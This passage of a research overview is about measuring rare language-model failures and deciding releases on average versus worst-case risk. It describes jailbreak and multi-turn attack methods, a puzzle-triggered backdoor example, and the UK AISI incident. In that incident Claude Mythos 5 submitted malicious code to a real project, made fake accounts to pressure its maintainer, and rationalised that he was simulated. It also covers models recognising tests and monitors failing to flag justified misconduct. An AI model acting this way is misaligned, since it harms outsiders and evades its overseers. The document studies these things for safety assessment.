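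The comparison couldn't test the smallest estimates because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure. This excluded 73 percent of the requests for Phi-4. The earlier figure of just under one in a million for Phi-4's answer on xenophobia comes from importance sampling, and 10,000 ordinary answers would almost certainly have contained no failure at that rate or even at ten times that rate. If the steered model had missed half of the ways Phi-4 can fail, this comparison wouldn't have revealed it. The high estimates for reworded requests are better supported, because ordinary sampling quickly produced harmful answers to them.

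Liu and colleagues use a method called Weighted Ensemble, which writes many answers in parallel with the original model instead of a proposal, and pauses at intervals to copy the ones that seem headed for failure. Suppose 100 half-written answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look hostile. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and thin out the other 98. If ten of the 50 copies end in failure, they add 0.004 to the estimate. Poor choices about which answers to copy make the estimate noisier, but it is still correct on average. Assessors can also reuse the same answers if they change the definition of a failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss failures under the new one.

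A cheaper approach gives up that guarantee. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself and measure how the failure rate changes with the blend. They call this *logit path extrapolation*, after the scores (logits) that a model converts into token probabilities:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version

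The less safe version writes the answer at α = 0, and the original writes it at α = 1. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, once the rate was below 50 percent. If the model fails 10 percent of the time at α = 0.5 and 1 percent at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of about 0.03 percent for the original.

Angell and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3 4B. The less safe model was a version with its tendency to refuse removed. Among harmful requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row, they tried to pick out the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. Using the line, they did this as well as with ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than with importance sampling. But the test measured only ranking, so a method that overstated every rate tenfold would have scored just as well. The importance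 sampler also used the less safe model without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made. And the line is not guaranteed to stay straight for other models or failures.

All of these numbers refer to a model's own distribution of answers, usually to one prompt at one randomness setting. To turn them into an expected number of failures, an assessor also needs to know how often people send that prompt.

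### Rare prompts

No formula gives the probability that a user will type a particular message, so researchers who want to reweight prompts have mostly made up their own prompt distributions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) used the name *low probability estimation* for the general problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce an output too rare to find by random sampling, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

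The experiments used three very small language models and eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and strings of shouted capitals. A "failure" meant that the model predicted one particular token next. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

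Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled prompt tokens more often if they tended to push the model toward the target token. The other adapted GCG, the gradient-guided attack, into a random walk that visits prompts in known proportions. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate the ratios P(x)/Q(x). Human red-teamers usually can't calculate them, because they don't know how likely they were to write a given prompt.

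The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which records the model's activations on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would fail. It doesn't need any failing prompts. The better of the two methods splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

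Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this recombination method. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, is more interested in activation extrapolation, because sometimes no search can find a failure. The standard example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. ARC's main worry is a model that behaves well in training but misbehaves when it sees signs that it has left training, since a red team might never produce those signs.

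Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced them, so its estimate was zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts of the activations may still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real assessor wouldn't have.

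Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the space of activations in stages toward the failure. It did better than recombination on two of the three models when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. An assessor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason.

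Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling over prompts to more capable models. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999 percent. They replaced the names and numbers in school math problems with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82 percent of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came when two-sevenths of the balls were blue. In one such case, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

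Kim and colleagues used this clustering to build a proposal with the *cross-entropy method*. The method starts by filling the blanks uniformly at random, makes the values that appear in failures more likely, then samples again from the updated distribution. After ten rounds, importance sampling with defensive mixing estimates the failure rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this method.

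That result depends on the definition of failure, which counts an error only when the model gets no correct majority among 16 answers. This filters out random slips and leaves systematic mistakes. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same problem was only 6 percent. On other problems, savings were at most 18-fold, and some were close to zero. The method helps most when a model nearly always succeeds and its remaining failures have something in common.

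The resulting rates can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061 percent of the time. But these rates assume that every value that can fill a blank is equally likely. If a textbook's exercises used sevenths especially often, the same model would fail at a different rate on them.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

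*Subset simulation*, which *SCARCE* (2026) describes as a long-established method in structural engineering, splits one tiny probability into several larger ones. Suppose a failure means reaching level 4 on some scale of severity. The chance of doing so is:

P(level 4) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(level 3 | level 2) × P(level 4 | level 3)

Here P(level 2 | level 1) is the chance that a case that reaches level 1 also reaches level 2. If each factor is 10 percent, the product is 1 in 10,000, and an assessor can estimate each factor from a moderate sample.

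*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to replies that run to at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power. Its system, RareTrap, requires no access to the tested model beyond its replies, so it works on commercial models. RareTrap gets its distribution of prompts from a small language model called the *surrogate*, which represents each token as a point in its internal space. To make a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in that space and joins the tokens nearest those points.

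The system sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and keeps the tenth that produce the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and keeps only changes whose replies are at least as long as the cutoff. This gives a new set of 1,000, and the process repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore:

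0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335 percent

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

Eshra and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat these figures as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. Users don't write prompts by picking tokens near random points, and which tokens those are depends on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 ran past 20,000 tokens 54.5 percent of the time with prompts based on its own token space and 0.93 percent of the time with prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, so neither number is the model's real failure rate.

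Assessors can use a shared surrogate to compare models on the same prompts, though the size of the difference between models may depend on the surrogate. With one surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B got stuck in repetition at similar rates, 5.7 and 5.0 percent. With another, Nemotron's rate was seven times as high as Qwen's.

Subset simulation also depends on a score that shows progress toward the failure. Reply length is one such score, but a flat refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying. A failure may also have no near misses. In the pharmacy example, a search that kept refining typed questions to get slightly worse dosage advice might never try a pasted table. Subset simulation agreed with ordinary sampling in four cases where Eshra and colleagues could compare the two, and they claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range they checked.

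### Confidence intervals for invented conversations

An assessor can also skip the reweighting and report the failure rate under a distribution that is rich in failures. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* for conversations in which a user works toward a dangerous goal, such as making a toxin, through a series of milder questions. They call the result a *certification*, a bound on the failure rate that holds with stated confidence over a precisely defined distribution.

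For each goal, the team had language models write related questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. A conversation is a random route through these questions, and it counts as a failure if GPT-4o, the grader, judges that any reply gives away the dangerous information. The team defined four kinds of route, drew 50 conversations of each kind per goal, and calculated 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals for the failure rate. The table shows the median interval across 40 cybercrime goals.

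| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Linked questions | Linked questions that end near the goal | Route that adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

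Random questions with occasional jailbreak text were the kind of conversation in which DeepSeek-R1 failed most often and Claude Sonnet 4 failed least often. Someone who saw only that column would estimate Claude's failure rate at about 9 percent, but the last two columns suggest that it is about a third.

The intervals are valid for the distributions that Wang and colleagues defined, but they don't measure how often real attackers succeed. A real attacker might ask better questions, or give up after one refusal. In the last column, the models didn't face the same distribution, because the route moves toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. That column compares how models respond to the same attack strategy, not to the same set of conversations.

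Wang and colleagues argue that fixed tests underestimate the danger. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower end of the interval was more than 5 percentage points above the success rate of single questions in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and route. It exceeded the success rate of fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22. So most of the difference came from asking several questions in a row, which a fixed test can also do.

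Each of these conversations ran only once, so a model that fails a given conversation one time in ten would usually pass it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating bounds on the elicitation probability of each sampled prompt. Its program checks the model's possible answers, starting with the most probable, and adds up their probabilities. If the acceptable answers found so far total 90 percent and the failures total 2 percent, the elicitation probability must be between 2 and 10 percent. These bounds have no sampling error, but they still depend on the grader.

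They then drew prompts at random from a defined set of hostile contexts, such as malicious system prompts wrapped around a request. They counted a context as risky if its elicitation probability exceeded a chosen threshold. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of these contexts were risky for each of five open models on tests of privacy, code security and toxicity. The method requires the model's weights. The 42 percent applies to the hostile contexts in that set, not to the contexts a typical user creates.

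### Reweighting real conversations

A developer with logged conversations can apply importance sampling to the deployment distribution, or at least to past traffic. It needs only the rate at which it picked conversations of each kind, not a formula for the probability of each conversation.

Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of logged conversations as risky, and the developer takes half of a 10,000-conversation test from that 1 percent. Flagged conversations are then 50 times as common in the test as in the logs, so each failure among them has a weight of 0.02, while a failure among the others would have a weight of 1.98. If the model fails in 20 of the flagged conversations and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 4 in 100,000. A random test of the same size would probably have found no failures.

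The standard error of this estimate is only about 22 percent, but it doesn't account for failures that the classifier can't recognize. The developer also tested 5,000 of the conversations that the classifier labeled safe and found no failures. By the rule of three, that result allows for up to 59 failures per 100,000 conversations overall, about 15 times the estimate. Testing more flagged conversations wouldn't lower this bound, so the developer would have to test more of those labeled safe.

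## Why do long agentic tasks escape both methods?

Suppose the pharmacy turns its assistant into an agent that works overnight, checking stock, comparing suppliers and placing orders. One night's work takes 500 steps, each made up of a single action, such as opening a file, and its result. The full sequence of steps is a *trajectory*.

An agent might misread a supplier's list at step 40, save the wrong pack size in a file, and treat the figure as fact when it opens the file at step 300. The agent created that context itself, rather than a customer or an attacker, and another model would have created a different one. An older model's logs therefore contain few of the contexts that a new model will create, even if both get the same requests.

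The agent's tools also hold information outside the conversation. An order placed at step 200 changes the stock at step 400, so nobody can work out from the text alone what a tool would have returned. OpenAI notes that one trajectory can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of files, network responses and temporary faults.

Long tasks also take many tokens to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model that can work over millions of tokens on one task. When its context fills up, it continues from a summary of its earlier work, a process called *compaction*. If a chat reply takes 500 tokens, a task of 2 million tokens uses the same number of tokens as 4,000 replies. An assessor with enough tokens for a million replies could run only 250 such tasks, and 250 clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate of 1.2 percent.

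### How fast tasks are growing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

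The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. When the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

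These hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the model's running time or number of steps. Still, if people give each model tasks near the limit of its ability, a model released 3.6 months after its predecessor will get tasks about twice as long. The predecessor's logs will contain little evidence about behavior in the second half of those tasks.

### From the risk per step to the risk per task

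Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 500 steps is:

**1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent**

At a million tasks a day, about 5,000 would contain a failure.

This suggests that an assessor could test agents on steps taken from anywhere in the logs, without running any task from start to finish. By the rule of three, 300,000 steps without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per step, and so below 0.5 percent per 500-step task.

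The last part of that calculation holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. But those chances must be the new model's, in the contexts it creates, and they may rise as a task goes on. Suppose the risk per step is 1 in 100,000 for the first 400 steps and 1 in 1,000 for the last 100, when the agent has run out of legitimate options. The risk for the whole task is then about 10 percent, but a test that stopped at step 400 would put it at 0.4 percent.

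Steps from the same task also provide less evidence than separate draws, because they share a history. If outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect for 500 steps is about 51, so the 300,000 steps from 600 tasks count as only about 5,900 independent ones. The bound then rises to about 1 in 2,000 per step. Over 500 steps, that adds up to a bound of 25 percent per task, which is too high to be useful.

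Assessors can avoid this problem by counting whole tasks. If 600 complete tasks contain no failures, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.5 percent per task, whatever happens inside them. But showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks would take 30,000 tasks without a failure, or 15 million steps. The tasks also have to be independent, and they may not be if the agent keeps notes from one night to the next.

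A task can also fail without containing a failed step. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations in which each exchange looks low-risk by itself but the whole is harmful. For example, a user may split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers. The per-step risks can then add up to zero even though the task fails, so the grader has to read the whole trajectory.

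Such graders are also hard to test. In one existing dataset, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had only one, so a program could have scored perfectly just by counting messages. Mishra and colleagues built a dataset in which every conversation has eight user messages.

### Bounds built up turn by turn

Another approach is to find the worst case for a single turn and multiply. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) do this for conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Let p be the lowest chance that the model stays safe for one more turn, over all the safe states a conversation can be in and all the messages an attacker may send. The chance of staying safe for k turns is then at least:

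**pᵏ**

This bound holds even if the attacker adapts to every reply, but it shrinks quickly. When p is 95 percent, the bound falls to 60 percent after ten turns and 8 percent after 50.

The team improves the bound by grouping similar states of the conversation and treating a move between groups as riskier than staying in one. In their example, a 20-turn conversation makes three such moves. If the model is 98 percent safe on turns within a group and 70 percent safe on moves, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24 percent. Assuming 90 percent safety on every turn would give 12 percent. They also prove that improving the bound requires some assumption of this kind, because pᵏ is exact when every turn is an independent risk.

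Even the improved bound is weak. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 36 percent at five turns to 2 percent at 20. In tests with an attack that escalates gradually, the model stayed safe in 55 percent of five-turn conversations and 22 percent of 20-turn ones. The formal guarantee doesn't cover that attack, because it applies only to attackers who change a few characters of a given message.

The same tests show that multiplying can overstate the risk. Under the character-level attack, Llama 2 stayed safe in 66 percent of five-turn conversations. If each block of five turns were an independent risk, it would have stayed safe in 19 percent of 20-turn conversations, but it did so in 30 percent. Conversations that stayed safe through the early turns were probably the safer ones to begin with.

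Bounding the risk of a 500-step task by combining bounds on each step would require a very strong bound per step. Even if all 100 of the team's samples per group were clean, the rule of three would still allow a 3 percent risk per step. The lower bound on the chance of completing all 500 steps safely would then be 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 4 million. To guarantee 99.5 percent safety over the whole task, the assessor would have to show that the risk at every step stays below 1 in 100,000 in the worst context. That requires solving the worst-case problem for single steps, which adversarial search doesn't do.

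### Simulating the tools

To sample whole tasks, an assessor needs working tools for the model to use. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would be realistic but could cause real damage. Rebuilding every outside system as it was on the day of the original task is often infeasible. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex, limited to cases where they had the full state of the code. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4. The team had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn, which can include many tool calls, while GPT-5.4 made up the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

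- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any connection failure that occurred at the time.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** Examples from other conversations show what a given tool usually returns.
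- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up but can't change anything.

A judge model, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw the real final turn and the simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50 percent.

This impressive result shows only that one judge couldn't tell the difference. The team alternately tuned the simulator's and the judge's prompts over eight rounds, and both use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. A stronger judge might still find a reliable clue.

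The judge also compared only final turns. The old model produced everything before them, so the test doesn't show whether the simulation would stay convincing over hundreds of steps taken by the new model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new kind of failure is likely to occur on such a path.

A simulation can look real and still give the wrong failure rate. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct, so a simulator that produced slightly too few of them could look real to any judge and still make the agent look safer than it is. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding traffic with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behavior did roughly match the real ones, within the margin of error, but this was the easiest case because the simulator had a record of the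 same model doing the same work.

### Starting a search in the middle

Long tasks hamper adversarial search differently, by making each attempt slow and its result hard to interpret. Suppose the pharmacy's agent does something dangerous only after 300 steps of failed attempts to find a drug that is out of stock. A search with 800 tries, the limit Nasr and colleagues set in most of their experiments, would need 240,000 steps just to reach that point on every try. The searcher would also wait 300 steps for each result and then not know which steps had mattered. A small change at step 10 could change what the agent does afterward and make two attempts impossible to compare.

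A searcher can save time by starting partway through a task. The searcher can restart from step 300 of an earlier run if someone saved the state of the tools as well as the text. Otherwise, the searcher can write a history of the first 300 steps and insert it into the context. But the model may notice that the history doesn't match its files or its own way of working, and treat the task as a test.

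Invented histories can be realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports that its test setup produced trajectories that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But a realistic history may still be one the model would never produce. If the model misbehaves after an inserted history, the searcher has found a dangerous context but still doesn't know whether the model could reach it by itself.

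### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, a dangerous late-stage context arose by itself while UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

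In the worst case, the model tried to compromise an unrelated software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute hadn't been looking for this behavior. Its *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

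Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by going back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They replaced the model's work so far with a compacted summary, removed the summary's misleading references to simulation, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools.

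The added information did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. These replays all start from one history, so they measure the risk in that context and not across hacking tests in general.

The researchers also questioned the model in the same contexts. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. Further additions made this answer more common but didn't change what the model did. An assessor who found exactly the right context but only asked the model a question would therefore have passed it. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for three of them it largely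 disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs of drift. In the replays with 16 additions, they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. Some of its arguments relied on contexts it had created. For instance, it cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because every invalid argument they identified favored continuing the task. They suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

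To see how widespread the behavior was, they wrote 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started in the middle of a long task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
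|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if the attack had been easier, so its clean result is weaker evidence of safety. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of context before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27 percent of runs, and a longer test might have shown what it would do next.

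The models' awareness of the test complicates the comparison in both directions. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real ones. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. They recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said so about a real person.

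### Watching agents at work

Because tests before release reach so few late contexts, developers also monitor agents in use. Monitoring covers the contexts the model actually creates, including late ones, and can stop a trajectory before the agent does damage. After the July incident, UK AISI also searched old records for similar behavior it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 test transcripts containing nearly 4 million messages by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

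In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI describes testing a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model started a second coding session with a risky setting it didn't need. The test is useful evidence about known kinds of misconduct, but past incidents can't show how much the monitor misses when an agent does something new.

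Monitoring errors also add up over a long task. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 10,000 raises a false alarm in about 5 percent of 500-step tasks. But length can help detection when misconduct lasts for many steps, because the monitor has several chances to catch it. If it has an independent 30 percent chance of detecting each of ten bad steps, it catches at least one of them 97 percent of the time.

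That independence is doubtful too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If the same false justification covers all ten steps, a monitor that accepts it once may accept it every time, which would keep the chance of catching the misconduct close to 30 percent.

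## Should a release decision rest on average behavior or on the worst case?

At launch, the pharmacy assistant failed about 29 times per million messages, but in one of its five contexts it recommended a dangerous dose 98 percent of the time. A developer who goes by the average might release it, and one who goes by the worst case would not. More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both figures are correct.

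### The case for the average

One argument for the average starts from the premise that harm comes from actual use. A failure in a context that never arises hurts nobody. If N is the number of uses per year and s(c) is the severity of a failure in context c, then:

**expected harm per year = N × Σ D(c) × p(c) × s(c)**

Average harm is the sum of the harm in each case, weighted by how often that case comes up, and the worst case is one term in the sum. This assumes that harms add up, so that 10,000 failures are 10,000 times as bad as one. That is reasonable when the failure is giving someone the wrong opening hours. But if 10,000 pharmacies run the same agent and it orders the wrong drug for all of them on one night, the resulting shortage could be much worse than 10,000 separate mistakes.

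A second premise is that every capable model fails somewhere. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, all 13 models failed at least once. A rule against any failure would block every model and couldn't separate careful developers from careless ones. This is a good argument against judging a model by its worst case over all possible prompts. It is weaker against a rule that covers a narrow set of contexts and counts only severe failures, such as "nothing a customer can type leads to a lethal dose," which some products might meet.

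The last premise is that a release decision should count the likelihood of harm and the model's benefits, which a pure worst-case rule leaves out. If customers without the assistant would guess their doses and get 100 per million dangerously wrong, keeping it off the market would do more harm than the assistant's 29 failures. This argument requires a developer to know what people would do without the model. It is also weaker when the people who benefit aren't the people at risk, as when a model helps its users but also helps someone attack a stranger.

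### Weighting severity by likelihood

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, apply this reasoning to requests for harmful help. They score a response by the following product:

**expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the plan, given the response**

They assume that this probability falls as the plan's *execution cost* rises, which includes expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. A language model rated the severity and execution cost of each request on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

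Toxic prompts from two collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13. The average for prompts in four standard test sets was about 1.5 times as high, so the tests overrepresent elaborate plots. Models also refused elaborate requests more reliably. Among requests of medium severity, one open OpenAI model complied with 34.4 percent of those at the lowest cost level, 6.9 percent at the next and none at the highest. Chen and colleagues call this pattern *inverse risk calibration* and want red teams to test realistic threats instead of hypothetical worst cases.

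Their argument is strongest for requests of equal severity. If two plans would do the same damage, a model should be at least as careful with the one that more people could carry out. Comparisons between different levels of severity depend on the scale, and five-point ratings can't represent million-fold differences in damage. Suppose an assessor multiplies severity by likelihood, scoring likelihood as 6 minus the cost. A plan for a nuclear weapon, with severity 5 and cost 5, scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a petty fraud, with severity 2 and cost 1, scores 2 × 5 = 10. If the weapon would actually do a million times as much damage, the fraud is the greater risk only if people are over a million times as likely to carry it out.

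The probability also depends on who is asking. A plan that is too expensive for nearly every user may be affordable for one well-funded group, and logs of ordinary conversations contain little information about that group. Some people could carry out the plan without the model's help.

*SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, includes this last factor. Its score for an answer that isn't a refusal is:

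severity × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5 and the other two ratings from 1 to 4. Because the formula adds those two ratings, a fully executable answer that gives the user nothing new still receives five-eighths of the maximum for its severity. The least useful answer to a severity-5 request scores 1.25, more than the 1 scored by the most useful answer to a severity-1 request. These choices may be defensible, but they show how much an expected-harm score depends on the formula rather than on data.

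### The case for the worst case

People who argue from the worst case often do so for different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several that he thinks researchers confuse with one another.

The most important consideration for a release decision is that someone may be optimizing against the developer. If one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, ordinary users will almost never type it, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. In the formula for expected harm, the attacker changes D(c). The same reasoning applies to a misaligned model that looks for a harmful action its overseers won't notice. Even if few of the possible actions are harmful, the model may find one because it isn't choosing at random.

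Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the possibilities are bad. Shlegeris gives the example of training, which might produce a misaligned model because most of the models it could produce are misaligned. If half were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting a good one. The risk depends on the share of bad cases, not on whether any exist. The same applies to most pharmacy customers, who aren't trying to make the assistant fail.

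There are also reasons to direct effort at bad cases. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Researchers who expect things to go well may still study bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. Preventing many unlikely failures one by one can also be worthwhile. If a hundred independent failures each have a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 9.5 percent.

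Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with reducing the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on worlds where they do. The cryptographer's reason is an answer to the second question, so it justifies research on pessimistic cases but doesn't by itself justify withholding a model from release.

A worst-case standard has another advantage when nobody knows the deployment distribution. An average of elicitation probabilities can't exceed the largest of them, so for any distribution D over a stated set of contexts S:

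Σ D(c) × p(c) ≤ max p(c)

If an assessor could prove that p(c) is at most one in a million for every context c in S, the overall failure rate would stay within that limit however traffic changed within S. But this requires an upper bound on the worst case, and a successful search provides only a lower bound.

The hardest case is a model that behaves badly only in situations that testers can't create. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a model programmed to do something catastrophic if it receives the solution to a particular logic puzzle. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't trigger the behavior. One proposed remedy, relaxed adversarial training, gives the searcher credit for describing a dangerous input without producing it. In this example, pointing to the rule inside the model would be enough, but doing so for a real model would require a way to read such rules.

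Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research should bound worst-case outcomes because losses may be *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A system that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 0.1 percent. Navaie points to aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but doesn't propose that number for AI. The comparison supports strict standards but not a pure worst-case rule, since the aviation target limits how often catastrophic failures happen rather than ruling them out.

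Navaie also writes that a passed test may itself be evidence of deception, which is true only in a limited sense. Suppose aligned models always pass, deceptive models pass 95 percent of the time, and openly misbehaving models pass 10 percent of the time. A pass makes open misbehavior much less likely, which can raise the probability of deception, but it slightly lowers the odds of deception relative to alignment.

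### Low stakes and high stakes

According to Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment*, average behavior is enough when a situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If the traffic changes, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

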